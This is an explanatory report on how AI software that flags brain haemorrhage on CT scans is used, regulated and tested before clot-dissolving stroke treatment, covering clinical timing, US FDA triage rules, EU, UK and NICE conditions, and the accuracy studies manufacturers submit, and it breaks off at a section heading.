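# Safety assurance for AI imaging tools in time-critical treatment: detecting brain haemorrhage before stroke thrombolysis

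## The stroke decision, the brain scan and the software between them

A stroke is a sudden loss of brain function caused by a failure of the brain's blood supply. In an ischaemic stroke a clot blocks an artery, and in a haemorrhagic stroke a vessel bursts and bleeds inside the skull. Ischaemic strokes make up more than 80% of strokes in the United States and more than 60% worldwide, according to the current American Heart Association and American Stroke Association guidance, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026).

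Ischaemic strokes, caused by a blocked blood vessel, and haemorrhagic strokes, caused by bleeding, can look the same at the bedside but need opposite treatment. Thrombolysis, an injection of a drug that dissolves clots, can save brain tissue after an ischaemic stroke but can kill a patient who is bleeding. Doctors therefore scan the head first, usually with non-contrast CT, a fast X-ray scan without injected dye on which fresh blood usually appears bright.

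Several companies sell software that analyses these scans and alerts clinicians to suspected intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding anywhere inside the skull). NICE, which assesses medical technologies for the health service in England, describes nine products that look for bleeding on non-contrast CT, one of them discontinued since January 2022. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can check, that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Here the setting involves a treatment decision that clinicians make within minutes and often cannot reverse.

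### From arrival to the drug

*Short-Term Safety and Effectiveness for Tenecteplase and Alteplase in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Rousseau, Weber and colleagues, 2025) analysed 79,550 patients who received thrombolysis in US hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The median time from when patients were last known to be well was 68 minutes to hospital arrival and 124 minutes to treatment. With those median times, a 70-year-old woman who was well at 20:00 and then lost her speech and the strength of her right arm would reach hospital at 21:08 and receive the drug at 22:04.

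A doctor examines the patient and scores her deficits on a standard stroke scale. A nurse checks her blood sugar, because very low or very high sugar can cause stroke-like symptoms. The team judges whether the deficits are disabling, meaning they would stop her from washing, walking or eating on her own. If they are not disabling, the guideline advises against thrombolysis, because trials in mild stroke found no benefit.

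She then goes to the CT scanner. The guideline requires brain imaging to exclude haemorrhage before any treatment that reopens an artery, and describes 25 minutes from arrival as an achievable target. On that timing, she would be scanned at about 21:33, leaving staff half an hour to read the scan, decide whether to treat, speak to her family and draw up the drug.

Few other tests come between the scan and the injection. Prabhakaran and colleagues advise clinicians not to wait for clotting tests unless they have a reason to expect an abnormal result, and not to delay the drug for scans of the arteries or of blood flow. They reason that the trials which established thrombolysis used non-contrast CT alone. This makes treatment faster, but clinicians must rely almost entirely on one plain scan to exclude haemorrhage, with no later test to catch an error.

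The guideline accepts either alteplase or tenecteplase. Staff give alteplase as a small first dose followed by an hour-long infusion, which they can stop partway if they notice a problem. Tenecteplase is simpler to give because it is a single injection lasting five to ten seconds, but that leaves no chance to stop partway.

Patients who arrive later, or who wake with symptoms, need more imaging. In every row of the table, clinicians must also have excluded haemorrhage.

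| Time | Further imaging | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4.5 hours of onset, disabling deficit | None | Strong (class 1) |
| Onset unknown, within 4.5 hours of noticing symptoms | MRI pattern that indicates a recent stroke of limited size | Moderate (class 2a) |
| 4.5 to 9 hours after last known well, or on waking, within 9 hours of the midpoint of sleep | Blood-flow imaging, analysed by software, that shows salvageable tissue | Moderate (class 2a) |
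| 4.5 to 24 hours, large vessel occlusion, no access to thrombectomy | Imaging that shows salvageable tissue | Weak (class 2b) |

A large vessel occlusion is a clot in one of the brain's main arteries, and thrombectomy is its mechanical removal. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a short summary for clinicians, emphasises the top row, which is rapid treatment within 4.5 hours without advanced imaging. Most of the pressure to read the plain CT quickly comes from these cases.

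### Who reads the scan

In the UK, according to NICE, a radiologist, diagnostic radiographer, stroke physician or emergency physician may review the non-contrast CT, depending on who is available. Scans of the arteries and of blood flow are more likely to go to specialists. The scan used to check for haemorrhage therefore has the widest range of readers.

At a large stroke centre during the day, a radiologist may look at the images while the patient is still on the scanner table. At night, a radiologist in training or the on-call stroke doctor often reads them first, and the formal report comes later. A smaller hospital may have no radiologist in the building after hours. Of the 1,800 US hospitals that Rousseau and colleagues studied, 208 were comprehensive stroke centres, the most fully equipped type, 1,079 were primary stroke centres and 513 were neither. The median hospital gave thrombolysis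 about 23 times a year, so an emergency physician who works a share of the shifts there will face the decision only a few times a year.

For hospitals without their own staff to read scans, the guideline recommends teleradiology, in which a remote specialist reads them. For hospitals without neurological expertise, it recommends a video link to a stroke specialist, or telephone advice if no link exists. Some cities also run mobile stroke units, ambulances that carry a CT scanner and have a neurologist on board or available by video.

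Reasonable evidence supports remote reading. In pooled trials that Prabhakaran and colleagues cite, stroke neurologists reading remotely agreed with a blinded expert committee on 95.4% of scans when judging whether the images ruled out thrombolysis. The figure covers every kind of imaging contraindication and disagreements in both directions, so it does not give a rate of missed bleeds. It does show that the human reading against which any software should be compared is good but fallible.

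### Harm from bleeding, harm from delay

A contraindication is a finding that makes a treatment too dangerous to give. Some, such as pregnancy or a spinal tap in the past week, are relative, meaning a doctor may weigh them against the benefit. Acute haemorrhage on CT is an absolute contraindication, and Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, lists it with no exceptions. When a vessel in the brain bursts, clotting slows the bleeding, and thrombolysis breaks down that clot along with any other. No trial has measured how much harm this causes, because the trials used CT to exclude these patients.

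The drug also causes bleeding in some patients whose scans were clear. Emberson, Lees and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity*, pooled individual records of 6,756 patients from nine randomised trials of alteplase. Symptomatic haemorrhage, defined as a substantial bleed into brain tissue within seven days, occurred in 6.8% of patients on alteplase and 1.3% of controls. Fatal haemorrhage occurred in 2.7% and 0.4%. Under a narrower definition limited to the first 36 hours, the symptomatic rates were 3.7% and 0.6%.

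Tenecteplase seems to carry a similar risk of symptomatic bleeding to alteplase. *Tenecteplase versus alteplase in patients with acute ischemic stroke* (Hagag, Kormod and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials and found a risk ratio of 1.12 at the recommended dose (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.52). In the Canadian AcT trial, the rates of symptomatic bleeding within 24 hours were 3.4% with tenecteplase and 3.2% with alteplase, according to the summary in *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions*.

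These background rates make it harder to tell later whether software caused harm, because a bleed after thrombolysis does not show that anyone missed a bleed before it. To check, an investigator has to have experts reread the scan taken before the injection.

The benefit of thrombolysis, which is weighed against the risk of bleeding, shrinks as treatment is delayed. In the table, a good outcome means no symptoms, or symptoms without loss of usual activity, three to six months later.

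| Delay to treatment | Good outcome, alteplase | Good outcome, control | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 1.75 (1.35–2.27) |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 1.26 (1.05–1.51) |
| Over 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 1.15 (0.95–1.40) |

The percentages can be compared fairly only across each row, because patients with severe strokes tended to receive treatment earlier, which lowers both percentages in the top row. Emberson and colleagues conclude that for every 100 patients treated, about 10 more are free of disability if treatment starts within three hours, and about 5 more if it starts between three and 4.5 hours, but that treatment also causes about 2 early deaths from haemorrhage. They estimate that the benefit reaches zero at 6.3 hours, though the interval is wide, from 5.0 to 13.8 hours.

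Shorter delays also matter. In US registry data that the guideline cites, each 15 minutes saved was associated with 4% higher odds of walking independently at discharge and 4% lower odds of dying in hospital. Hospitals that treat quickly may also do other things well, so these associations don't prove that speed caused the better outcomes. Even so, they give reason to think that an extra check on the scan could harm patients if it delays treatment. A false alarm of haemorrhage can also harm the patient if the drug is withheld while someone reviews the scan.

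### Which bleeds are hard to see

Doctors classify intracranial haemorrhage by where the blood lies. Intracerebral haemorrhage is bleeding into the brain tissue. This type most often mimics an ischaemic stroke, and a large one shows up as a bright mass that few readers would overlook. Intraventricular haemorrhage lies in the fluid-filled chambers at the brain's centre, where a small amount can settle into a thin layer at the back. Subarachnoid haemorrhage spreads through the fluid over the brain's surface and may show only as a faint line in one groove. Subdural haemorrhage collects beneath the brain's tough outer membrane, and epidural haemorrhage collects between that membrane and the skull, usually after an injury.

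Thin subdural bleeds are easy to miss because they lie against bone, which is also white on CT. As the blood ages over days and weeks, it fades to the same grey as brain and then turns darker, so it can no longer be identified by its brightness. Small bleeds low in the skull are also hard to see because dense bone there causes streaks across the image. Any bleed is harder to detect if the patient moves during the scan.

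An older person can also arrive with both an ischaemic stroke and a thin subdural bleed, if a blocked artery makes them fall and hit their head. The blocked artery explains all the symptoms, so they give the person reading the scan no reason to look for blood.

Bright spots on the scan can have causes other than bleeding. Calcium deposits can resemble a small haemorrhage, and a fresh clot inside an artery can also appear bright. Such a clot supports giving the drug, so mistaking it for a bleed would reverse the decision.

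Microbleeds are the faintest form of bleeding, tiny traces of old haemorrhage that show on MRI. Prabhakaran and colleagues advise against delaying treatment to look for them, and regard thrombolysis as reasonable in a patient known to have up to ten. Acute haemorrhage on the scan is the absolute contraindication. Software or readers that treated every trace of past bleeding as disqualifying would deny treatment to patients who could benefit.

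The guideline uses "ICH" for intracerebral haemorrhage, while some manufacturers use it for intracranial haemorrhage. NICE describes Aidoc ICH and Viz ICH as detecting intracranial haemorrhage, but Rapid ICH and qER as detecting intracerebral haemorrhage. A hospital that relies on the abbreviation when choosing a product could assume that it detects subdural or subarachnoid bleeding when it was not designed to.

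### From image to alert

When the scanner finishes, the hospital's network sends a copy of the images to a server running the software, either on site or in a remote data centre. A program checks that the images are the right kind, for instance a head CT without dye and with slices of suitable thickness. A neural network then analyses them. This is a mathematical model whose internal settings the developers adjusted on many labelled scans until its output matched the labels.

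That output is a score, such as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software compares it with a threshold that the manufacturer has normally fixed in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the software sends an alert to a phone or moves the scan up the radiologist's worklist, sometimes with the suspect area marked. Otherwise it does nothing. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms, so setting it involves judging whether a missed bleed or a false alarm is worse.

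The absence of an alert, unlike an alert, can mean several things. The score may have fallen just under the threshold or far below it. The scan may also have failed to reach the server, or the analysis may still have been running when the clinician looked. Unless the screen displays the status of each scan, a clinician cannot tell a negative result from no result.

Three measures describe how often the software is right. Each compares the software's output with a reference standard, a judgement treated as the truth, such as agreement among expert readers. The counts below are invented and assume 1,000 patients with suspected stroke, 100 of whom have a haemorrhage.

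| | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of scans with haemorrhage that the software flags, here 90 of 100 (90%). *Specificity* is the share of scans without haemorrhage that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900 (95%). *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged scans that have no haemorrhage, here 855 of 865 (98.8%).

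The negative predictive value is closest to what a doctor about to give thrombolysis wants to know, but it is also the easiest to misread. It depends on how common haemorrhage is, so a high value may reflect the patients more than the software. If the same software were used at a hospital where only 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, it would miss 2 of the 20, still one in ten, yet its negative predictive value would rise to 99.8%. A device that never raised an alert would score 98% there.

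### Three uses of one output

The ten missed bleeds in the table have very different consequences depending on how clinicians use the result.

One use of the software is to reorder the reading queue, moving flagged scans forward while a radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, that scan waits its ordinary turn, or slightly longer if flagged scans have moved ahead of it. The patient loses time, but nobody gives thrombolysis before the scan is read. This use offers our patient little, since a stroke team normally wants her scan read at once.

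The software can also act as a second reader. The clinician interprets the scan first, then compares that reading with the software's output. A miss by the software does harm only if the clinician has missed the same bleed. Suppose the clinician alone overlooks 5 haemorrhages in 100. If the software's errors were unrelated to the clinician's, both would miss about one haemorrhage in 200. The true figure would probably be higher, because thin subdural bleeds are hard for both to detect and a clinician who sees no alert may look less carefully.

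Rule-out use treats the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no haemorrhage, with no further check to catch one the software misses. All ten patients are therefore assumed to be free of bleeding, and those who otherwise qualify for thrombolysis receive a drug that can kill them.

There is still a serious argument for rule-out use, because waiting for a human reader delays treatment. In the invented table, 1.2 of every 100 unflagged patients are bleeding. If half of treated patients would walk out of hospital unaided, the registry association implies that about one more per 100 would do so for every 15 minutes saved. Skipping a 15-minute wait therefore exposes about as many patients to a potentially fatal error as it helps to walk, which is a bad trade-off. Skipping an hour's wait might help about four per 100, and the trade-off looks less clear. It also changes if the software is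 more sensitive, if haemorrhage is rarer, or if the doctor at the bedside can read the scan competently without waiting for anyone. The case for relying on an unflagged scan is thus strongest in a small hospital at night, where a capable reader is also least likely to be available to catch a haemorrhage the software missed.

Manufacturers and regulators can specify which of these uses a product is for, but the clinician determines how it is used. If the radiologist's report is still pending and no alert has appeared on the phone, an emergency physician may take the lack of an alert as reassurance and give tenecteplase. With no change in what the software displays, the physician has then used a tool installed to reorder a queue as the test for haemorrhage.

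## What regulators allow the software to be used for

A company that wants to sell haemorrhage software in the United States must state what the product is for, who will use it and on which patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses the product against this statement, known as its intended use. The agency controls what manufacturers sell and claim, but generally leaves doctors free to use a cleared product as they judge best. Device law therefore does little to prevent doctors from using the software to rule out haemorrhage.

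### The US triage category

The FDA created its triage category for ContaCT, Viz.ai software that looks for signs of a large vessel occlusion and alerts a specialist, because no comparable device was on the market. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT* describes the software as a notification-only tool that runs in parallel with the normal workflow. The classification applied from 13 February 2018, and the formal order followed in the Federal Register (2020). The FDA now regularly clears haemorrhage products in the same category. Hall (2025), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, reported one such clearance, for Scaida BrainCT-ICH, in December 2025.

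The regulation 21 CFR 892.2080, as reprinted by FindLaw, defines triage software as software that notifies a set list of clinicians that an urgent scan is ready for review. The software may move that scan up the reading queue, but it may not remove any scan from the queue, or mark or highlight a location in the original image. It works alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases".

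The ban on removing scans matters because, if the software took unflagged scans out of the queue, a scan with a haemorrhage it had missed might never be read. The ban protects patients only if someone reads the scan before they are treated, which is a safe assumption for most head scans but much less so in stroke.

Some manufacturers promise more than the regulation requires. In January 2026, the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage software for brain aneurysms (FDA, 2026). Aidoc states that the product neither removes scans from the queue nor lowers their priority. With a single reader, this can be only loosely true. If ten scans are waiting, each takes five minutes to read, and an alert moves the last one to the front, the other nine patients each wait five minutes longer.

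The FDA sorts devices into three classes according to the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective (Federal Register, 2025). Triage software is in class II, the middle class. The general rules on manufacturing and labelling are not enough for devices in this class, so the FDA adds legal requirements, called special controls, that are specific to each type of device.

For triage software, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm, including its inputs, its limitations and its effect on patient care. It must fix the test protocol and choose the test scans in advance. It must then measure the software's accuracy in a standalone test and show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time to review. The test scans must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different machines, to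 estimate performance in each. The manufacturer must also supply a hazard analysis, which describes how the device could cause harm.

Other controls require the labelling to describe the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, the device's test results and the situations in which it may fail. None of the controls requires a study in which clinicians make treatment decisions using the software's output, or a warning against using the software to rule out haemorrhage. The wording on ruling out haemorrhage varies between products.

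Triage products normally reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Brainomix compared its stroke software with Rapid NCCT Stroke, and CuraCloud compared CuraRad-ICH with a product called Accipio Ix. Both comparisons were with another triage tool. Clearance therefore means that the FDA considered the new product about as safe and effective as an existing one for reordering a queue, not that the agency compared the software with a doctor deciding whether to give thrombolysis.

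### How detection and diagnosis software differ

Other US categories let software do more with the image. Detection software may draw a clinician's attention to a suspicious area, according to Innolitics' *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image*. Diagnosis software helps characterise a lesion that someone has already found, and eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* restricts it to suspected cancers.

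| US category | What the software does | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts clinicians to a scan that may need urgent review | 21 CFR 892.2080 |
| Detection | Marks or highlights parts of an image that may be abnormal | 21 CFR 892.2070 |
| Diagnosis | Helps to characterise lesions as suspicious for cancer | 21 CFR 892.2060 |
| Detection and diagnosis | Combines both tasks | 21 CFR 892.2090 |

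The software's intended use determines its regulatory category. When a commenter gave examples of image analysis software during an earlier rule change, the FDA replied in the Federal Register (2020) that one was probably a diagnosis device and another probably a triage device. In principle, products in different categories could therefore use the same neural network.

The evidence required also differs. For detection and diagnosis software, the special controls require testing of whether readers perform better with the software than without it. Manufacturers usually run a study in which many clinicians read the same scans with and without the software, which is slow and expensive. Triage software does not need such a study, so a company that has built a good haemorrhage detector has a reason to sell it as a triage tool, even if hospitals will value it mainly for the bleeds it finds. To sell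 it for rule-out use, so that doctors could treat without waiting for a reading, the company would have to submit a different intended use to the FDA, with evidence to support it.

### What the haemorrhage labels permit

In November 2023, the FDA cleared Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke to check non-contrast CT scans for both large vessel occlusion and intracranial haemorrhage. It is cleared for use in adults within 24 hours of symptom onset or of when they were last known to be well. The 70-year-old woman scanned an hour and a half after losing her speech would qualify.

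Brainomix does not intend its software to detect isolated subarachnoid haemorrhage, which may show only as a faint line in one groove of the brain. The company explains in the clearance file that it optimised the analysis for dense volumes within the brain tissue. The indications do not mention subdural haemorrhage by name or exclude it, so a hospital would need to ask the manufacturer what its tests showed for that type.

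The label also rules out use on patients who have had brain surgery in the past six weeks or a stroke in the past four, and on scans affected by movement, tumours, abscesses, coils or shunts. Staff may not know an unaccompanied patient's history when the scan is taken, and confused patients often move in the scanner. Unless the software detects these conditions and reports that it could not analyse the scan, someone has to remember to disregard its result.

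An alert from the Brainomix product includes a compressed preview image, which clinicians may not use for diagnosis. The label makes "notified clinicians" responsible for opening the full images on a proper viewer, and Aidoc's 2026 aneurysm label uses nearly the same wording. Read literally, this duty applies only to clinicians who have received an alert. If the software misses a bleed, it sends no alert, so the only safeguard is the general rule that the standard of care continues.

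The caution about rule-out use has a similar gap. It states that the Brainomix product is not intended as a rule-out device, but the instruction that follows covers only large vessel occlusion, not haemorrhage. It says that clinicians should not assume a scan without an alert excludes an occlusion, and that every patient should have a scan of the arteries. The FDA's 2022 warning to clinicians about over-reliance on large vessel occlusion software may explain this emphasis. Yet the scan of the arteries can reveal an occlusion that the software missed, whereas a patient eligible for thrombolysis usually has no later test that would reveal a missed bleed.

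CuraRad-ICH was cleared in April 2020. Unlike the Brainomix label, its clearance file, which Innolitics reproduces, explicitly states that CuraCloud does not intend the product to "rule out hemorrhage or otherwise preclude clinical assessment of CT studies", or to serve as the sole basis for a clinical decision. The file also describes the output as "Suspected ICH (Yes or No)", which the software returns to the hospital's worklist program. If that program displays the "No", the clinician sees what looks very much like a negative test result, even though the label forbids using it as one.

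| Product and year of US clearance | Target | Wording on rule-out use |
|---|---|---|
| CuraRad-ICH, 2020 | Acute intracranial haemorrhage | Not intended to rule out haemorrhage |
| Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, 2023 | Intracranial haemorrhage and large vessel occlusion | Not a rule-out device; specific instruction covers only large vessel occlusion |
| BriefCase-Triage, 2026 | Brain aneurysm | None in the indications; not a diagnostic device |

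These differences probably have little legal effect, because every triage product must leave the standard of care in place. They matter more for training, because few emergency physicians will read a clearance file. Most will learn what the software is for from a local protocol or a short session with the supplier. A hospital can take the warning about haemorrhage directly from the CuraRad-ICH label, but if it bases its instructions on the Brainomix label, it will have to write the warning itself.

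### The 2026 guidance on decision-support software

Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, a decision-support program is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, reports and clinical guidelines.
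3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct the decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

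The revision did not change the status of haemorrhage software. A program must meet every criterion to avoid being regulated as a device, and any program that analyses a CT scan fails the first. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a program that analyses images to tell an ischaemic stroke from a haemorrhagic one. Such a program remains a device even if it explains its reasoning clearly and its maker insists that the doctor decides.

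Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. According to the National Law Review, the version of 6 January removed most references to time-critical decisions but left at least one, perhaps by oversight. The correction of 29 January deleted those that remained in the discussion of the third criterion. The regulator now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

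The FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers only one recommendation. It does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy could cover a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a single suggested diagnosis. But software for urgent stroke decisions would still fail the fourth criterion. For example, the guidance classifies a program as a device if it uses a radiologist's score from a suspected stroke patient's head CT to indicate whether to start a specific drug, even though the program doesn't analyse the image itself.

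In explaining the fourth criterion, the FDA describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. It can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a necessary action because the software didn't prompt them, and the agency expects it to grow when time is short. This concern is in tension with the triage labels, which depend on clinicians reading the full images independently under the same time pressure. The two positions are compatible, since a competent reader can assess a CT scan directly without understanding the algorithm. A physician with little training in reading head CTs is less able to make this independent check, particularly when the software has raised no alert.

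### The petition to skip premarket review

On 22 October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company with nine FDA clearances, petitioned the agency to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, including all four categories in the table above. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one cleared triage product could have released others without a new submission, provided it monitored them after release and met requirements on transparency and user training. The existing special controls would have stayed in force. A company whose only clearance was for an aneurysm alert could therefore have launched haemorrhage-detection software before the FDA had seen any test of it.

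Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. The United States may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. Newer products can look for more than 100 findings on one chest X-ray, and the company considers the FDA's evidence requirements poorly suited to such broad software. Patients suffer from the delay in rural hospitals, where an X-ray taken at night may wait hours for a reading. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* also reports the petition's legal argument that the FDA already had the necessary authority and had granted a partial exemption in 2018.

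This argument has some merit, because a haemorrhage tool can't help patients while it is held up in review. The dispute was over whether a manufacturer's record with one product is good evidence about its next product.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) argued that the FDA should keep premarket review. Accuracy depends on the training scans, the patients and the hospital's workflow, so software that works in one setting can do much worse in another. The society also pointed out that this kind of software fails without any visible malfunction, by missing a finding or giving a scan the wrong priority, and that systems for monitoring it after release are still underdeveloped. It did agree with Harrison.ai that current rules make software too hard to update, and it wanted the FDA to fix that.

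Radiologists consulted for the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) worried about who would check the software if the FDA exempted it from 510(k) review. Hospitals receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI software, and small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims about its performance. They would also lose the public summaries of 510(k) submissions, currently the main source of information about these products. If the FDA granted the exemption, the College wanted manufacturers to publish equivalent summaries and join an independent national registry. It also wanted distribution limited to sites whose main users could interpret the images without the software, which would have excluded some of the small hospitals with the least night-time help.

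Under the legal test for such exemptions, the FDA considers, among other factors, whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe before it caused harm. If the agency does not respond within 180 days of receiving a petition, the law makes the exemption take effect automatically. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before that deadline.

Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the fullest account of why the FDA refused the exemption. The agency found that clearance for one product does not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the methods a different product would need. Even among triage tools, a new target calls for different test scans, a different reference standard and a different understanding of the clinical risks. The petition would also have let manufacturers judge whether their own monitoring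 plans were adequate, with no way for the agency to evaluate them. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds the risk of false results and the limits of post-market monitoring. Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026) reports that the agency concluded that the exemption was against the public interest and that it could not legally grant it.

According to the petition, radiologists would readily notice any decline in the software's performance by looking at the images. The FDA rejected this claim because the true diagnosis is often unknown until after the software has contributed to a mistake. It gave the example of screening mammography, where only a biopsy can show whether an alert was correct. Thrombolysis poses the same problem, because a bleed after treatment does not show that the software missed one beforehand.

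By the FDA's own count, over several years it put every 510(k) submission under a particular radiology product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. In many cases the manufacturer already held a clearance for similar software. The FDA concluded that experience does not guarantee adequate testing, while *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* takes this as a sign that the requirements themselves need re-examining. A hold pauses a review until the manufacturer supplies more information, so the figure alone cannot show whether the reviewers prevented harm or asked for too much. It does show that they routinely raised questions before sale that no outside body would have had to raise under the exemption.

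Manufacturers can still use a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves specified updates in advance so that each one doesn't need a new submission. Harrison.ai considers these plans too limited. It also supports proposals to accept standalone tests, instead of studies with readers, as the main evidence of safety, arguing that clinicians routinely verify the software's output. For a stroke team working at night, this assumption needs testing more than any other.

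### Device law in the EU and the UK

The European Union classifies medical software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if decisions based on it could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Official EU guidance lists software that analyses images to make a diagnosis for treatment decisions in acute stroke as an example of class III. The stated purpose matters as much in Europe as in the United States, because a manufacturer that describes its product as reordering the queue of scans to be read can argue for a lower class.

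In all three classes a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated, must assess the manufacturer before the product can carry the CE mark needed for sale. Products certified under the older device directives may stay on the market if they meet certain conditions, until December 2027 for class III and December 2028 for most lower-risk devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including the software rule.

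The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, which it classes as high-risk. This includes haemorrhage software in class IIa or above. Providers will have to manage risks, document their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act specifically requires that these people be able to guard against automation bias. As passed in 2024, it applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet bind manufacturers in late 2026.

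The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies regulations from 2002 that derive from older EU directives. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices until 2028 or 2030, depending on which law they were certified under, and the MHRA has proposed accepting them indefinitely. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report serious incidents. The MHRA also plans to raise the risk class of some software. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

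### NICE's conditions for the health service

Device law determines whether a hospital can buy haemorrhage software. In England, NICE advises on whether the health service should use it. Its guidance HTG708, first published in January 2024 under another number, is considerably more cautious than a market clearance. It allows e-Stroke (from Brainomix), RapidAI and Viz to be used for suspected stroke while their makers and hospitals gather more evidence. Ten other products, including Aidoc, qER and CINA Head, are for research only, and the health service may not pay for them from its core budget. Accipio is also on the research list, although a version of it was the benchmark for the US clearance of CuraRad-ICH.

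The difference arises because the two bodies ask different questions. The FDA asked whether CuraRad-ICH performed about as well as an existing triage tool. NICE looked for evidence that the software changed how quickly patients received treatment, or how many received it, and found some for only three products. Even for those, it could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the software, because hospitals may have reorganised their stroke services at the same time.

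NICE attaches conditions to the three permitted products. A healthcare professional must review every scan, and hospitals must keep their existing reporting protocols. Staff should be cautious about changing their own findings because of a software result. Hospitals that share scans must also make sure the images are good enough to review remotely, since NICE sees faster sharing between hospitals as one of the main potential benefits. Together these conditions rule out treating a patient solely because the software did not flag the scan, and they do so more plainly than most of the US labels.

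The economic argument for the software rests mainly on clot removal rather than haemorrhage detection. In NICE's model, the software would probably be good value if it led to slightly more patients having a clot mechanically removed. A hospital that adopts it for this reason also gets a haemorrhage alert, for which the evidence may be much weaker. NICE found no study meeting its criteria that measured the accuracy of professionals using the software, and it has asked for research on whether the software helps them identify patients suitable for thrombolysis.

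## Accuracy tests submitted for market clearance

Before a triage product goes on sale in the United States, its manufacturer runs a standalone test, which measures how well the software sorts scans with no clinician involved. The FDA publishes a summary of the results. These tests have a similar design across companies, and most include fewer than 200 haemorrhages.

### How manufacturers design the test

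Manufacturers collect existing head CT scans from hospitals, so the software's output cannot affect the patients. They usually pick roughly equal numbers of scans with and without haemorrhage. If one scan in ten shows blood, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 bleeds. Adding positive cases, known as enrichment, lets a manufacturer estimate sensitivity from a few hundred scans.

Enrichment also distorts the negative predictive value. Aidoc tested the version of BriefCase that the FDA cleared in May 2022 on 220 scans, of which 104 showed haemorrhage, as implied by the percentages in the file that Innolitics reproduces. The software left 114 scans unflagged, and 110 of these (96.5%) showed no haemorrhage. Aidoc reported a negative predictive value of 99.29%, which matches a population where 15% of patients have a haemorrhage. A hospital would have to recalculate the value using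 the haemorrhage rate among its own patients.

Expert readers, usually neuroradiologists, supply the reference standard. For Innolitics' *JLK-ICH*, a product cleared in January 2025, two neuroradiologists labelled each of 376 scans, and a third settled the 30 (8%) on which they disagreed. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore be on scans that experts also disagree about. If the experts judge only the plain CT, a bleed too faint for any of them to see counts as no haemorrhage.

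The company also sets a performance goal before the test. For Brainomix 360 Triage ICH, cleared in July 2023, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. According to the file on Innolitics, this was the same goal used for Viz ICH, the existing product Brainomix compared its own with. Aidoc still used an 80% goal in the aneurysm test behind its January 2026 clearance, according to the FDA file. Using the same figure for sensitivity and specificity gives missed bleeds and false alarms equal weight. That may be suitable when the tool is used to order scans for reading, but before thrombolysis a missed bleed is usually much worse than a false alarm.

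Finally, the manufacturer measures the time to notification, or how soon an alert follows the scan. This test design goes back to ContaCT, the first triage product. Viz.ai tested ContaCT on 300 stored scans and, according to Innolitics, examined the typical time to notification in 85 of them.

### A test with 40 haemorrhages

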